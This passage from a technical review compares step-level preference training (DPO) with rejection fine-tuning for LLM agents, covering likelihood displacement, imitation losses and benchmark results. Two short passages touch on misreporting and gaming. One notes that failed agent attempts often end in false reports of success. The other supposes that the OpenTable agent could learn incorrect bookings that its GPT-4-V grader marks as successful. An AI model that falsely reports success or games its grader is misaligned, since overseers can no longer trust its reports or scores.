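where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two distributions differ and is never negative. Averaged over the reference model's own actions, log-probability can only fall when the model changes. This average includes bad actions as well as good ones, however, so training can still raise the good ones if the bad ones fall further. "Inevitably" is too strong for carefully selected actions, but a small decline on the chosen side is no reason to stop training.

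Contradictory pairs are another cause. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO update raises a response's probability when the response wins more of its comparisons than the model predicts, and lowers it when the response wins fewer. Suppose the model predicts that sorting by price will win 80% of its comparisons, but noisy re-runs mark it as chosen only half the time. Training will then make sorting less likely, even though sorting does no harm.

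Displacement also occurs outside the training pairs and in methods other than DPO. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both chosen and rejected responses lost probability on test data. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a similar decline in search agents trained with GRPO. Its remedy is a penalty that applies only when the total likelihood of an action in a response worth preserving has fallen.

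#### Finding the pairs responsible

Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the two responses in a pair similarly. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs that differed in score, the chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. Edit distance, which counts how many changes turn one text into the other, did not predict this effect, so a developer can't find the risky pairs just by comparing the wording of the two responses.

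In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% also raised it, but keeping more than that lowered it again. Filtering this strictly would leave very few step-level pairs to train on. CSO's best dataset had 671 pairs, so keeping 5% would leave about 34.

### Adding an imitation term

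The usual remedy is to add the ordinary imitation loss on the chosen side:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)\big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss penalises a fall in the chosen action's probability. In the example above, the DPO part falls by 0.644 while the imitation part rises by $2\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the bad outcome still lowers the total loss, from 1.693 to 1.249. The total would rise only if $\lambda$ were above about 0.32. Even a small $\lambda$ has some effect, though, because it makes the total lower for the better outcome, where the chosen action's log-probability rises to −8 and the total is 0.849.

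*From Coarse to Fine* (2026), which trains a planner for agents, adds such a term with a weight between 0 and 1. The stated reason is that DPO is sensitive to plan length.

The clearest evidence from agents is in the IPR experiments. Xiong and colleagues summed three equally weighted losses: DPO on whole attempts, DPO on the part of each attempt from the tested step onward, and imitation of the successful attempts. They then removed each loss in turn. The table gives average rewards on a scale of 0 to 100, and its first row shows the model before preference training.

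| Training | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60.2 | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| All three losses | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| Without DPO on whole attempts | 70.2 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| Without DPO from the tested step | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| Without imitation | 61.8 | 31.7 | 64.9 |

Removing imitation reduced performance the most in all three environments. On InterCodeSQL, where the agent queries a database, the score fell from 61.3 to 31.7, far below that of the model before preference training. Xiong and colleagues explain that DPO optimises only the relative difference between the two sides of a pair, which is a problem when far more actions are wrong than right. This fits the pattern in the table. An InterCodeSQL action is a free-form query, so lost probability can shift to countless wrong queries, while WebShop has only eight kinds of action and ALFWorld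 thirteen. However, they don't report the log-probabilities, so displacement is likely the cause but hasn't been demonstrated.

An imitation term isn't always necessary. Li and colleagues train CSO with the DPO loss alone and still improve their agent. Their pairs cover single actions instead of long continuations, which may limit the harm from training without one.

### Beta, the reference model and other training data

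The constant $\beta$ determines how large the gap must be before a pair has little further effect on training. With $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of 6 brings the loss to 0.049. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap must reach 30 for the same loss, so the model can move much further from the reference. Li and colleagues use 0.5, Xiong and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.5, and Xu and colleagues use 0.05.

Using a single $\beta$ treats all pairs as equally reliable. *SP^2DPO* (2026) argues that $\beta$ should vary with the reliability of each preference, which re-runs can measure. If the preferred action succeeded in all five re-runs and the rejected action in none, the pair could get a low $\beta$. A pair with three successes against one could get a high $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to the reference model on that decision.

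A loss that doesn't start at 0.693 points to a fault, such as a reference model that receives a differently formatted history.

In each round, Li and colleagues use the model from the previous round as the reference. This makes training more stable, but it also means that each round measures change only from the round before. If a useful action became seven times less likely in each of three rounds, it would end up 343 times less likely than at the start, but each round would show only a sevenfold decline. Recording the log-probabilities of a fixed set of good actions and comparing them with the original model's would reveal the total decline.

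The quality of the starting model also matters. Xue and colleagues found that a long first phase of imitation often produced a model that scored well at that stage but was harder to improve later. A short phase followed by RFT and preference training consistently did better.

Mixing successful attempts into the training data can keep the agent from losing useful behaviour, but those attempts need cleaning first. Xue and colleagues report that redundant steps in successful attempts made the agent fragile, so that it gave conflicting actions for the same screen or clicked the same spot endlessly.

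The training data also includes general material, such as science questions and text recognition, so that the agent keeps its other abilities. For the 32-billion-parameter EvoCUA, this material came from an earlier experiment and contained no long reasoning, although the base model had been built to reason at length. The agent's score on MMMU, a test of questions about images, fell from 78.1% to 68.1%, and its average output on general tests fell from 3,620 tokens to 2,514. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the data and the base model. With the same recipe and a base model that suited the data, general scores held roughly steady.

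### Losses that cover several steps

Some variants keep longer continuations in the pair. IPR's loss for the rest of an attempt adds up the changes in log-probability, relative to the reference model, of all later actions on each side. The environment's own probabilities cancel because the policy and the reference model act in the same environment. The loss doesn't correct for luck, however, so if a page failed to load on only one side, it still attributes the whole difference in outcome to the actions.

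Xu and colleagues give each step its own weight. A process reward model first scores every step between 0 and 1. The gradient for a pair of solutions is then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta c\left[\sum_{i} \alpha_i^w\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_i^w) - \sum_{i} \alpha_i^l\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_i^l)\right]$$

where $s_i^w$ and $s_i^l$ are the $i$-th steps of the chosen and rejected solutions, each conditioned on the text before it, and $c$ is the same pair-level factor as in ordinary DPO. With $r_i$ as the score of step $i$, the weights are

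$$\alpha_i^w = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}, \qquad \alpha_i^l = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}$$

so training pushes hardest on the best steps of the correct solution and the worst steps of the wrong one. When $\gamma$ is 0, all steps in a solution count equally. When it is very large, only one step counts, much as in Step-DPO.

The method beat Step-DPO on all four models on MATH, by 0.3 to 3.2 points. But its setting of $\gamma = 0.5$ would barely increase the weight on a bad step in a long agent run. In a 64-step failure with one step scored 0 and the rest scored 1, the bad step would get 2.6% of the weight, compared with 1.6% with equal weighting. A higher $\gamma$ would concentrate the weight on fewer steps, but then a wrong score from the reward model would do more damage.

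### Repeated rounds

A single round of training fixes only some of the agent's mistakes. Li and colleagues therefore run the updated agent on the tasks again, collect its new failures, build new pairs and train once more.

The old pairs become less useful as the agent improves. Once the model ranks a pair correctly, training on it has little effect on the weights. The agent may also have stopped taking the rejected action, so making that action even rarer changes nothing. Its remaining failures come from other steps. After the agent learns to pick the direct train at step 5, it still fails 40% of the time, perhaps because it misspells the passenger's name, and the pairs for step 5 cannot teach it to fill in the form.

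Fresh pairs do not guarantee steady progress. IPR improved for three or four rounds and then declined:

| Round | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| 2 | 63.7 | 58.2 | 70.2 |
| 3 | 68.2 | 59.2 | 74.7 |
| 4 | 71.3 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| 5 | 68.1 | 57.9 | 71.4 |

Xiong and colleagues suggest that the agent overfitted after exploring the same training tasks too often. Their main results use the best round for each environment. These results are somewhat optimistic, because a developer has to choose when to stop without looking at the test scores.

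Li and colleagues compared three methods over repeated rounds on the easiest GAIA questions, where their agent began at 46.2%. CSO reached 61.5% by round 2 and stayed there in round 3. IPR levelled off at 56.4%. ETO improved at first but had fallen below its starting point by round 3. Li and colleagues say this happened because ETO penalises every step of a failed attempt, which made the agent unlearn correct behaviour. The percentages fit a test of 39 questions, so CSO's lead over IPR is two questions.

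Gains also shrink with each round in EvoCUA. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the first round of RFT and DPO together added 6.3 points on OSWorld, and the second added 1.9.

Displacement may become more likely in later rounds, because an agent's good and bad actions tend to look more alike as it improves, and similar pairs carry the greatest risk. Razin and colleagues note that repeated preference training often starts from a model that is already fairly good, as in their refusal experiment.

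#### Whose data to use

After more than a thousand experiments, Xue and colleagues insist on strictly on-policy data for repeated training. They suspect that data from other models or older versions of the same model pushes the weights away from the direction set by earlier training, and that returning to it takes too much computation. They give no measurements to support this.

An experiment with CSO suggests that the rule matters more for the rejected side than for the chosen one. Li and colleagues kept the same critical steps and varied where the two actions came from:

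| Chosen action | Rejected action | GAIA questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Agent | 49.5 |
| Teacher | Teacher | 46.6 |
| Agent | Agent | 42.7 |

The fully on-policy pairs did worst, although the top and bottom rows differ by only seven answers out of 103. A teacher can show the agent something better than its own best attempt, but the teacher's mistakes may be ones the agent would never make. All three versions started from the agent's own failed attempts, so their histories were all on-policy.

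#### Stopping too early or too late

Xue and colleagues call the frequency of task-ending actions in the data the most critical variable to control. Their agent quickly learned to recognise that a task had failed, but recognising success was harder. With too many examples of successful endings, the agent stopped before it had finished, and with too few it didn't stop at all.

Preference pairs can accidentally upset this balance. Many failed attempts end with a false report of success, as in step 8 of the train booking. If a developer rejects those reports in thousands of pairs and rarely includes a correct report as the chosen action, the agent may learn that reporting success is always wrong.

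### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The loss does not start at 0.693 | The policy and reference model have different weights or inputs | Compare their log-probabilities on the same pair before training |
| The loss falls and the chosen action becomes much less likely | Likelihood displacement | Plot both sides separately on held-out pairs, then sample new actions from the same states to see what gained |
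| The loss stays near 0.693 | Contradictory pairs or a learning rate that is too low | Count how often the same action is chosen and rejected on the same page, then train on a few clean pairs |
| The model ranks training pairs correctly but not held-out ones | Too few distinct tasks or too many passes over the data | Hold out whole tasks and compare accuracy after each pass |
| Success falls after several rounds | Overfitting, stale pairs or penalties on sound steps | Test every round on a fixed validation set, and retrain the last round with fresh failures only |
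| The agent stops before finishing | Too many successful endings in the data | Count endings on each side of the pairs, and check unfinished tasks that the agent reported as done |
| The agent keeps going until it runs out of steps | Too few successful endings, or too many rejected ones | Measure how often it continues after the outcome check would already pass |
| The agent repeats clicks or acts inconsistently on the same screen | Redundant steps in the successful attempts | Count repeated actions, then filter those steps and retrain |
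| Reasoning grows longer without more successes | Chosen sides longer than rejected ones | Compare lengths within pairs, and retrain on pairs of equal length |
| General test scores or output length drop | General data in a different style from the base model's | Run the same general tests before and after training, with and without that data |

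## When preference pairs beat training on successes alone

Three studies trained the same agent with step-level preference pairs and with RFT, and in all three the pairs did better by 7 to 15 points. Those leads overstate what the pairs contribute, because the agents trained on pairs usually also had more rounds of training, help from a stronger model, or a wider search for good actions. In more closely controlled comparisons, the lead is between about one and eight points. It seems largest for agents that have already learned most of what they can from successful attempts.

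### The direct comparisons

Xiong and colleagues tested RFT and ETO alongside their own step-level method, IPR, and Li and colleagues did the same with theirs, CSO. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison with web agents. Its method tries several actions on each web page and builds a tree of the results. It estimates an action's value from the success rate of attempts that took that action and from a language model's ranking of the options. DPO then trains the agent on pairs of actions from the same page whose values differ by more than a set threshold.

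| Method and test | Before | RFT | Pairs of whole attempts | Step-level pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPR (2024), average of four test sets | 60.6 | 62.3 | 66.4 | 69.4 |
| Agent Q (2024), WebShop | 28.6 | 31.3 | 40.6 | 41.5 |
| Agent Q (2024), OpenTable | 18.6 | 67.2 | 71.8 | 81.7 |
| CSO (2026), GAIA | 35.9 | 34.9 | 38.9 | 49.5 |
| CSO (2026), xbench-DeepSearch | 23.0 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 29.0 |

The first row gives average reward on a scale of 0 to 100, and the others give the percentage of tasks solved. The tests differ too much to compare rows. OpenTable is a live website for booking restaurants, and xbench-DeepSearch has 100 web-research tasks. On OpenTable, both kinds of preference training started from the RFT model, and in the other rows they started from the model in the "Before" column. For whole-attempt pairs on WebShop, Putta and colleagues give 40.6% in their text but 37.5% in a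 figure caption.

### The same demonstrations but more rounds

Xiong and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate successful attempts by GPT-4. RFT then added the agent's own successes to those attempts, while ETO and IPR reused GPT-4's attempts as the preferred side of their preference pairs. Every method therefore used the same demonstrations, so IPR's lead can't be due to a better teacher.

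The number of training rounds might explain much of IPR's seven-point lead over RFT. The scores for ETO and IPR come from each method's best round, whereas RFT enlarged its dataset only once. After one round, IPR and RFT were tied on WebShop at 63.6 and nearly tied on InterCodeSQL, at 56.6 and 56.3. IPR led by more in ALFWorld's new rooms, 68.7 to 66.4, but that is only about three of 134 tasks. Most of its lead appeared in later rounds, and Xiong and colleagues don't report what RFT would have scored with as many rounds of fresh successes.

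In IPR's ablations, more than half of its lead over RFT came from the step-level pairs, which compare attempts from a particular step onward. Without these pairs, IPR is close to ETO with an added imitation loss. That version beat RFT by 2.8 points on WebShop, 1.7 on InterCodeSQL and 3.8 in ALFWorld's new rooms. Adding the pairs raised scores by another 4.9, 3.3 and 4.5 points. IPR also beat ETO on three other base models (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B), by 2.3 to 5.8 points in six comparisons, though these tests did not include RFT.

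IPR's score also depends on its imitation loss, without which it fell below RFT on all three tests. *AgentGym* (2024) similarly weights DPO and imitation equally when it trains agents on both successes and failures, and it cuts the learning rate to a tenth of its usual value to keep training stable. Such experiments compare RFT with a combination of imitation and preference pairs, so a win for the combination does not mean that pairs can replace successes.

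### How much of CSO's lead comes from its teacher

CSO has the largest lead over RFT, at 14.6 points on GAIA. The scores by difficulty imply that the agent answered 37 of the 103 questions before this training, 36 after RFT, 46 after IPR and 51 after CSO. If the scores are treated as independent, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 7 points. CSO's lead over RFT is about twice that, but its lead over IPR is only about 5 points. On the 100 tasks of xbench-DeepSearch, CSO solved 29 and IPR 24, so CSO's lead over IPR on the two benchmarks combined is still only about one standard error. Li and colleagues ran each experiment three times, which should make the true standard errors somewhat smaller.

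This agent probably had little left to learn from RFT. Its supervised training had used 47,000 pairs of tasks and demonstrations, and Li and colleagues collected its new attempts on the same tasks, so many of its successes would have repeated what it already knew. After RFT, the agent solved two more easy GAIA questions and three fewer of medium difficulty. This fits the skew towards easy tasks that the outcome filter causes, although changes this small could be due to chance.

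RFT used only the agent's own successes, while CSO learned from actions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered 62.1% of the GAIA questions correctly. The version of CSO built only from the agent's own actions is a fairer comparison. It answered 44 questions (42.7%) correctly. That reduces the lead over RFT from 15 questions to eight, which is only slightly more than the standard error. Claude still scored the steps in this version.

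Access to a teacher alone wasn't enough. ETO learned from the teacher's whole successful attempts and reached only 38.9%. A version of step-level DPO that used Claude's scores for every step and never re-ran an attempt also reached only 38.9%. This version improved only on the easiest questions, and Li and colleagues suggest that Claude's scores become less accurate as the reasoning gets harder.

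The quality of the judge matters even when re-runs check its choices. With Claude as the judge, CSO raised the agent's score on the easiest questions from 46.2% to 61.5%. With GPT-4.1, the score rose only to 53.3%, less than half the gain. Li and colleagues also tried using the judge without training the agent. At each step, the agent proposed five actions and carried out the one Claude scored highest. This raised the score to 56.2%, about two thirds of CSO's gain with Claude, but it requires a strong judge at every step whenever the agent is used.

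The experiments lack a useful control that trains the agent to imitate CSO's 671 chosen actions without the rejected ones. If that agent also reached about 49%, the benefit would come from the teacher's good actions, and the contrast with the agent's mistakes would add little. Comparing CSO with RFT can't show whether the contrast helps, because the two methods also train the agent toward different actions.

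### Short tasks and long ones

In Agent Q, the benefit of step-level pairs differed between the two environments. On WebShop, they scored only 0.9 points more than whole-attempt pairs. That is not a measurable advantage, because with 1,087 test tasks the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2 points. Song and colleagues' early experiment with single-action pairs on WebShop also failed to improve the agent. On OpenTable, the step-level method scored 9.9 points more than whole-attempt pairs and 14.5 more than RFT.

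Putta and colleagues suggest that task length explains this. An OpenTable booking takes 13.9 steps on average, and a WebShop purchase takes 6.8. In a short attempt, a loss that spreads the blame over every step still puts a good share of it on the mistake. The explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used different base models, and Xiong and colleagues' step-level pairs added 4.9 points on WebShop despite its short attempts.

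The OpenTable result also shows that RFT can greatly improve an untrained agent. One round on 600 successes raised Llama-3-70B from 18.6% to 67.2%, a gain more than three times as large as the later gain from step-level pairs. RFT added only 2.7 points for the WebShop agent, which had already trained on demonstrations from that shop.

Putta and colleagues don't report a second round of RFT on OpenTable, so part of the later gain may come from additional training. The evaluation is also weak because GPT-4-V both decided which training attempts had succeeded and graded the final tests. If the agent learned to make incorrect bookings that GPT-4-V marked as successful, its score would still rise.

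Training on pairs didn't teach the agent to explore, even where it improved results. After training on whole-attempt pairs, the WebShop agent nearly always chose from the first page of search results and ignored the buttons that lead to further pages. Adding tree search to the original agent at test time, without further training, raised its success rate from 28.6% to 48.4%, well above what training on either kind of pair achieved. Pairs can only compare actions that the agent, a teacher or a search has tried, so if none of them opens the second page, no pair will include opening it as the preferred action.

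### EvoCUA's extra stage

Xue and colleagues added DPO after RFT and measured what each stage contributed on OSWorld, in percentage points:

| Stage | 32-billion-parameter agent | 72-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| Short imitation phase | +2.62 | +2.14 |
| RFT | +3.13 | +3.69 |
| DPO on preference pairs | +3.21 | +3.02 |
| Another round of RFT and DPO | +1.90 | +1.82 |

The DPO stage produced similar gains for two different base models, so it's unlikely that it helped by accident. But neither agent got a second round of RFT in place of DPO, so we can't tell from the table whether training on the pairs was better than training on more successes.

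In a separate experiment, Xue and colleagues trained an early version of the 72-billion-parameter agent with RFT but without the imitation phase or DPO. The first round used 20,000 samples and gained 2.61 points. A second round with 226,000 samples raised the total gain to 6.79 points, and a third with a million raised it to 8.12. The second round added 4.2 points, more than DPO added in the main experiment. The total gain after three rounds is close to the 8.9 points that the imitation phase, RFT and DPO achieved together.

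Training on more successes can therefore produce much of the improvement that the pairs did, if the developer can generate enough successes. Xue and colleagues could because they had many tasks and virtual computers, but their returns diminished. The third round used more than four times as many samples as the second and added only 1.3 points. Preference pairs may be a more efficient way to continue from there, but they ended the experiment before testing this.

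### Three ways to train on the same pairs

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, kept the pairs fixed and changed how the model trained on them. At each state in an expert demonstration, they sampled one action from Qwen3-8B and paired it with the expert's action. Their own method, ACT, presents the two actions in random order and asks the model which is better. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for picking the expert's action, whatever reasoning it gives. The model then goes through ordinary imitation and online reinforcement learning, and from then on it produces actions without seeing candidates.

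For comparison, they replaced the first stage with either DPO on the same pairs or supervised training on the right choice, and kept the later stages the same. The table shows averages over three runs, as success rates for ALFWorld and WebShop and as scores from 0 to 100 for ScienceWorld.

| First stage | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
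| None | 94.3 | 90.8 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| Supervised training on the choice | 94.8 | 92.8 | 37.7 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 93.6 | 90.1 | 41.4 | 33.6 |
| ACT | 96.2 | 91.5 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

DPO raised the ScienceWorld score by 3.0 points, far more than the variation between runs, and the WebShop score by 1.9. It lowered both ALFWorld scores by 0.7, which is within the noise. The average gain over the four tests was 0.9 points. Supervised training on the same pairs left the average almost unchanged, so on some tasks contrasting the actions helped more than the extra data alone. ACT beat DPO on all four tests, by 1.1 to 2.6 points, which suggests that the pairs contain useful information that DPO misses.

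Extra training on the old data did not produce the same gains. Three more passes of imitation over the same demonstrations changed the scores by between −0.9 and +3.4 points. Three more passes of reinforcement learning, in place of a first stage, lowered all four scores, with ScienceWorld's falling from 30.5 to 20.1. EvoCUA's extra rounds of RFT helped more, probably because each round added new successes.

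These experiments test the training loss, not the search for decisive errors. Liu and colleagues never carried out the sampled actions and assumed that any action unlike the expert's was worse. Some of the rejected actions might therefore have worked, and many other pairs will concern steps that made no difference to the result. Pairs from verified errors could have a larger effect. Imitation and reinforcement learning both came after DPO, and may also have overwritten part of what the model learned from DPO.

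### Online reinforcement learning with step-level credit

Instead of storing pairs, a developer who can run many attempts could use online reinforcement learning and give each step its own credit while the agent trains. Xiong and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They used their re-run estimates as step rewards for proximal policy optimization (PPO), an online method, and it averaged 64.8 on their four test sets, between RFT at 62.3 and IPR at 69.4. PPO with only the final reward averaged 42.0 because it did very badly on ALFWorld, which they attribute to unstable training.

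That was in 2024, on an older model, and online training has since become more dependable. In the ACT experiments, online reinforcement learning after imitation raised Qwen3-8B's scores by 8.6 to 11.5 points on the four tests. The DPO stage changed the final scores by between −0.7 and +3.0 points. This suggests that online practice produced most of the improvement, although the experiments didn't compare the two methods directly, because the DPO agent also went through reinforcement learning afterwards.

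Newer methods assign step-level credit without a judge. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train search agents on questions with known answers. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the record so far, and the method measures how probable that model finds the right answer. If $\bar{\ell}_k$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls, the remaining gap and the credit for the next call are

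$$d_k = -\bar{\ell}_k + \epsilon, \qquad \delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, 0.1 in training. A search that halves the gap earns $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A search that finds nothing new earns 0, and one that makes the answer seem less likely earns a negative credit. Adding up the credits gives $\log(d_0/d_T)$, where $T$ is the number of calls, so the agent can't collect more by padding the attempt with pointless searches. In training, the method spreads each credit over nearby calls, since a search may only pay off when the agent opens a page it found, and adds the result to the usual GRPO score.

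With a 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised the average over four research benchmarks from 13.4 to 29.5, and TRACE raised it to 34.0. With a 30-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised the average from 16.7 to 32.5, and TRACE raised it to 38.1. Step-level credit can therefore help in online training too, but a method that assigns it by comparing attempts that passed through identical states did worse than plain GRPO on both models, with averages of 26.5 and 29.7. Each result comes from a single training run.

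*ReflectPO* comes closer to preference pairs. When it restarts a failed attempt partway through with a hint, it credits the new actions in proportion to how much better the second attempt ends than the first. On two tool-use benchmarks, Qwen3-8B started at an overall score of 39.6, and Reinforce++, the online method that *ReflectPO* builds on, raised it to 41.3. Adding step-level credit raised it to 43.2, and adding the restarted attempts raised it to 45.4. Step-level credit alone raised the function-calling score by 3.4 points but lowered the customer-service score by 2.3. With the restarts, both scores ended above those of Reinforce++.

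Neither TRACE nor *ReflectPO* includes DPO or RFT in its tests, so their results can't show whether online credit is better than stored pairs. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) adds a preference loss to online reinforcement learning and compares this with the same method without the loss, over three training seeds. In one control, the agent gets the same extra scoring information as a reward instead of through preferences. The paper reports gains on WebShop, but the preferences there rely on the shop's own scorer, which scores a product's attributes, options and price separately, and few practical tasks have a check that detailed.

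### How the scores have aged

Most of these agents were well behind the best ones even when their developers tested them, and the top benchmark scores have risen since. In January 2026, EvoCUA's 56.7% on OSWorld was the best result for a model with downloadable weights, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 62.9% with twice as many steps allowed. In tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 61.2% on a much stricter standard that counts only tasks the model solved every time.

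CSO's scores of 49.5% on GAIA and 29% on xbench-DeepSearch date from early 2026. By July, Tao and colleagues listed Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent with 30 billion parameters, at 70.9% and 75.0%. They listed the 4-billion-parameter TRACE agent at 44.6% and 49.0%, although it had never trained on demonstrations. The tests used different search tools, so the scores can't be used to rank the training methods, but they do show that an agent can score well above CSO using other methods.

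On ALFWorld, a newer base model mattered more than the choice of training method. In 2024, Llama-2-7B trained with IPR succeeded on 74.7% of tasks in new rooms. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with ACT, Qwen3-8B reached 79.9% with imitation alone and more than 90% after reinforcement learning. Their agent also received a list of the permitted actions at each step, which may have made the task easier. Scores on WebShop have changed less. The best 8-billion-parameter agent in the ACT experiments bought exactly the right product 42.8% of the time, about the same as Agent Q's larger model two years earlier.

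The old comparisons still show which method worked better for a given agent. They are weaker evidence of how large the difference would be for a current agent, whose remaining failures may have other causes. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, stronger starting models didn't consistently gain less from IPR, but all four models were small by today's standards.

### Conditions for an advantage

The clearest pattern across the studies is that RFT helps less when the agent has already learned more from successes. In the three experiments that began with an agent well trained on demonstrations, RFT changed the scores by between −3.0 and +2.7 points, which left room for pairs to do better. EvoCUA's agents had only a short imitation phase, and RFT gave them 3 to 4 points. The untrained OpenTable agent gained 48.6 points. This suggests using RFT first and turning to pairs once another round of RFT on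 fresh successes adds little. No study has tested that rule directly by varying the number of available successes for the same agent.

The table lists this and other conditions that could determine whether pairs are worthwhile. "Tested" means an experiment varied the condition while keeping the agent and benchmark the same.

| Condition | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Successes have little left to teach | RFT gains are small for agents already trained on demonstrations and large for an untrained one | Inferred from differences between studies |
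| The pairs are accurate | CSO lost six GAIA questions without re-runs, and did worse with a weaker judge | Tested, on few questions |
| Someone can supply better actions than the agent's own | CSO answered seven more GAIA questions with a teacher's actions | Tested, on few questions |
| Training also includes imitation | IPR fell below RFT without it, though CSO improved with DPO alone | Tested for IPR |
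| Tasks are long | Step-level pairs helped Agent Q on OpenTable but not on WebShop, while IPR's helped on WebShop | Inferred, with conflicting evidence |
| The outcome check is reliable | IPR and CSO both use it to decide which action is better | Inferred, since neither study varied the check |
| The environment can return to an earlier state | IPR and CSO need this for their re-runs, while EvoCUA builds pairs by comparing attempts | Required by some methods, with its effect on the result untested |

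The evidence that preference pairs help more when successes are scarce is weaker than it looks. Failures are then plentiful, but an agent that almost never succeeds also produces few good actions for the chosen side, and CSO's re-runs would seldom end in success. Pairs should help most on tasks the agent sometimes solves, or where a teacher can correct one decision and the agent can finish the rest. Putta and colleagues ran RFT first on the OpenTable agent, which began at 18.6%, because they considered its success rate too low to start with preference training.

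None of the direct comparisons covers software repair, which has some of the longest attempts and the most reliable checks. The closest evidence comes from Slinko and colleagues, who gained 1.3 points over RFT by masking harmful steps, a method that uses failed attempts but not preference pairs. Software tests make it easy to verify a correction, so coding agents might benefit more from pairs than web agents do. But judges find the decisive step in long software attempts only about a quarter of the time, and each re-run takes much longer, so the benefit could just as well be smaller.
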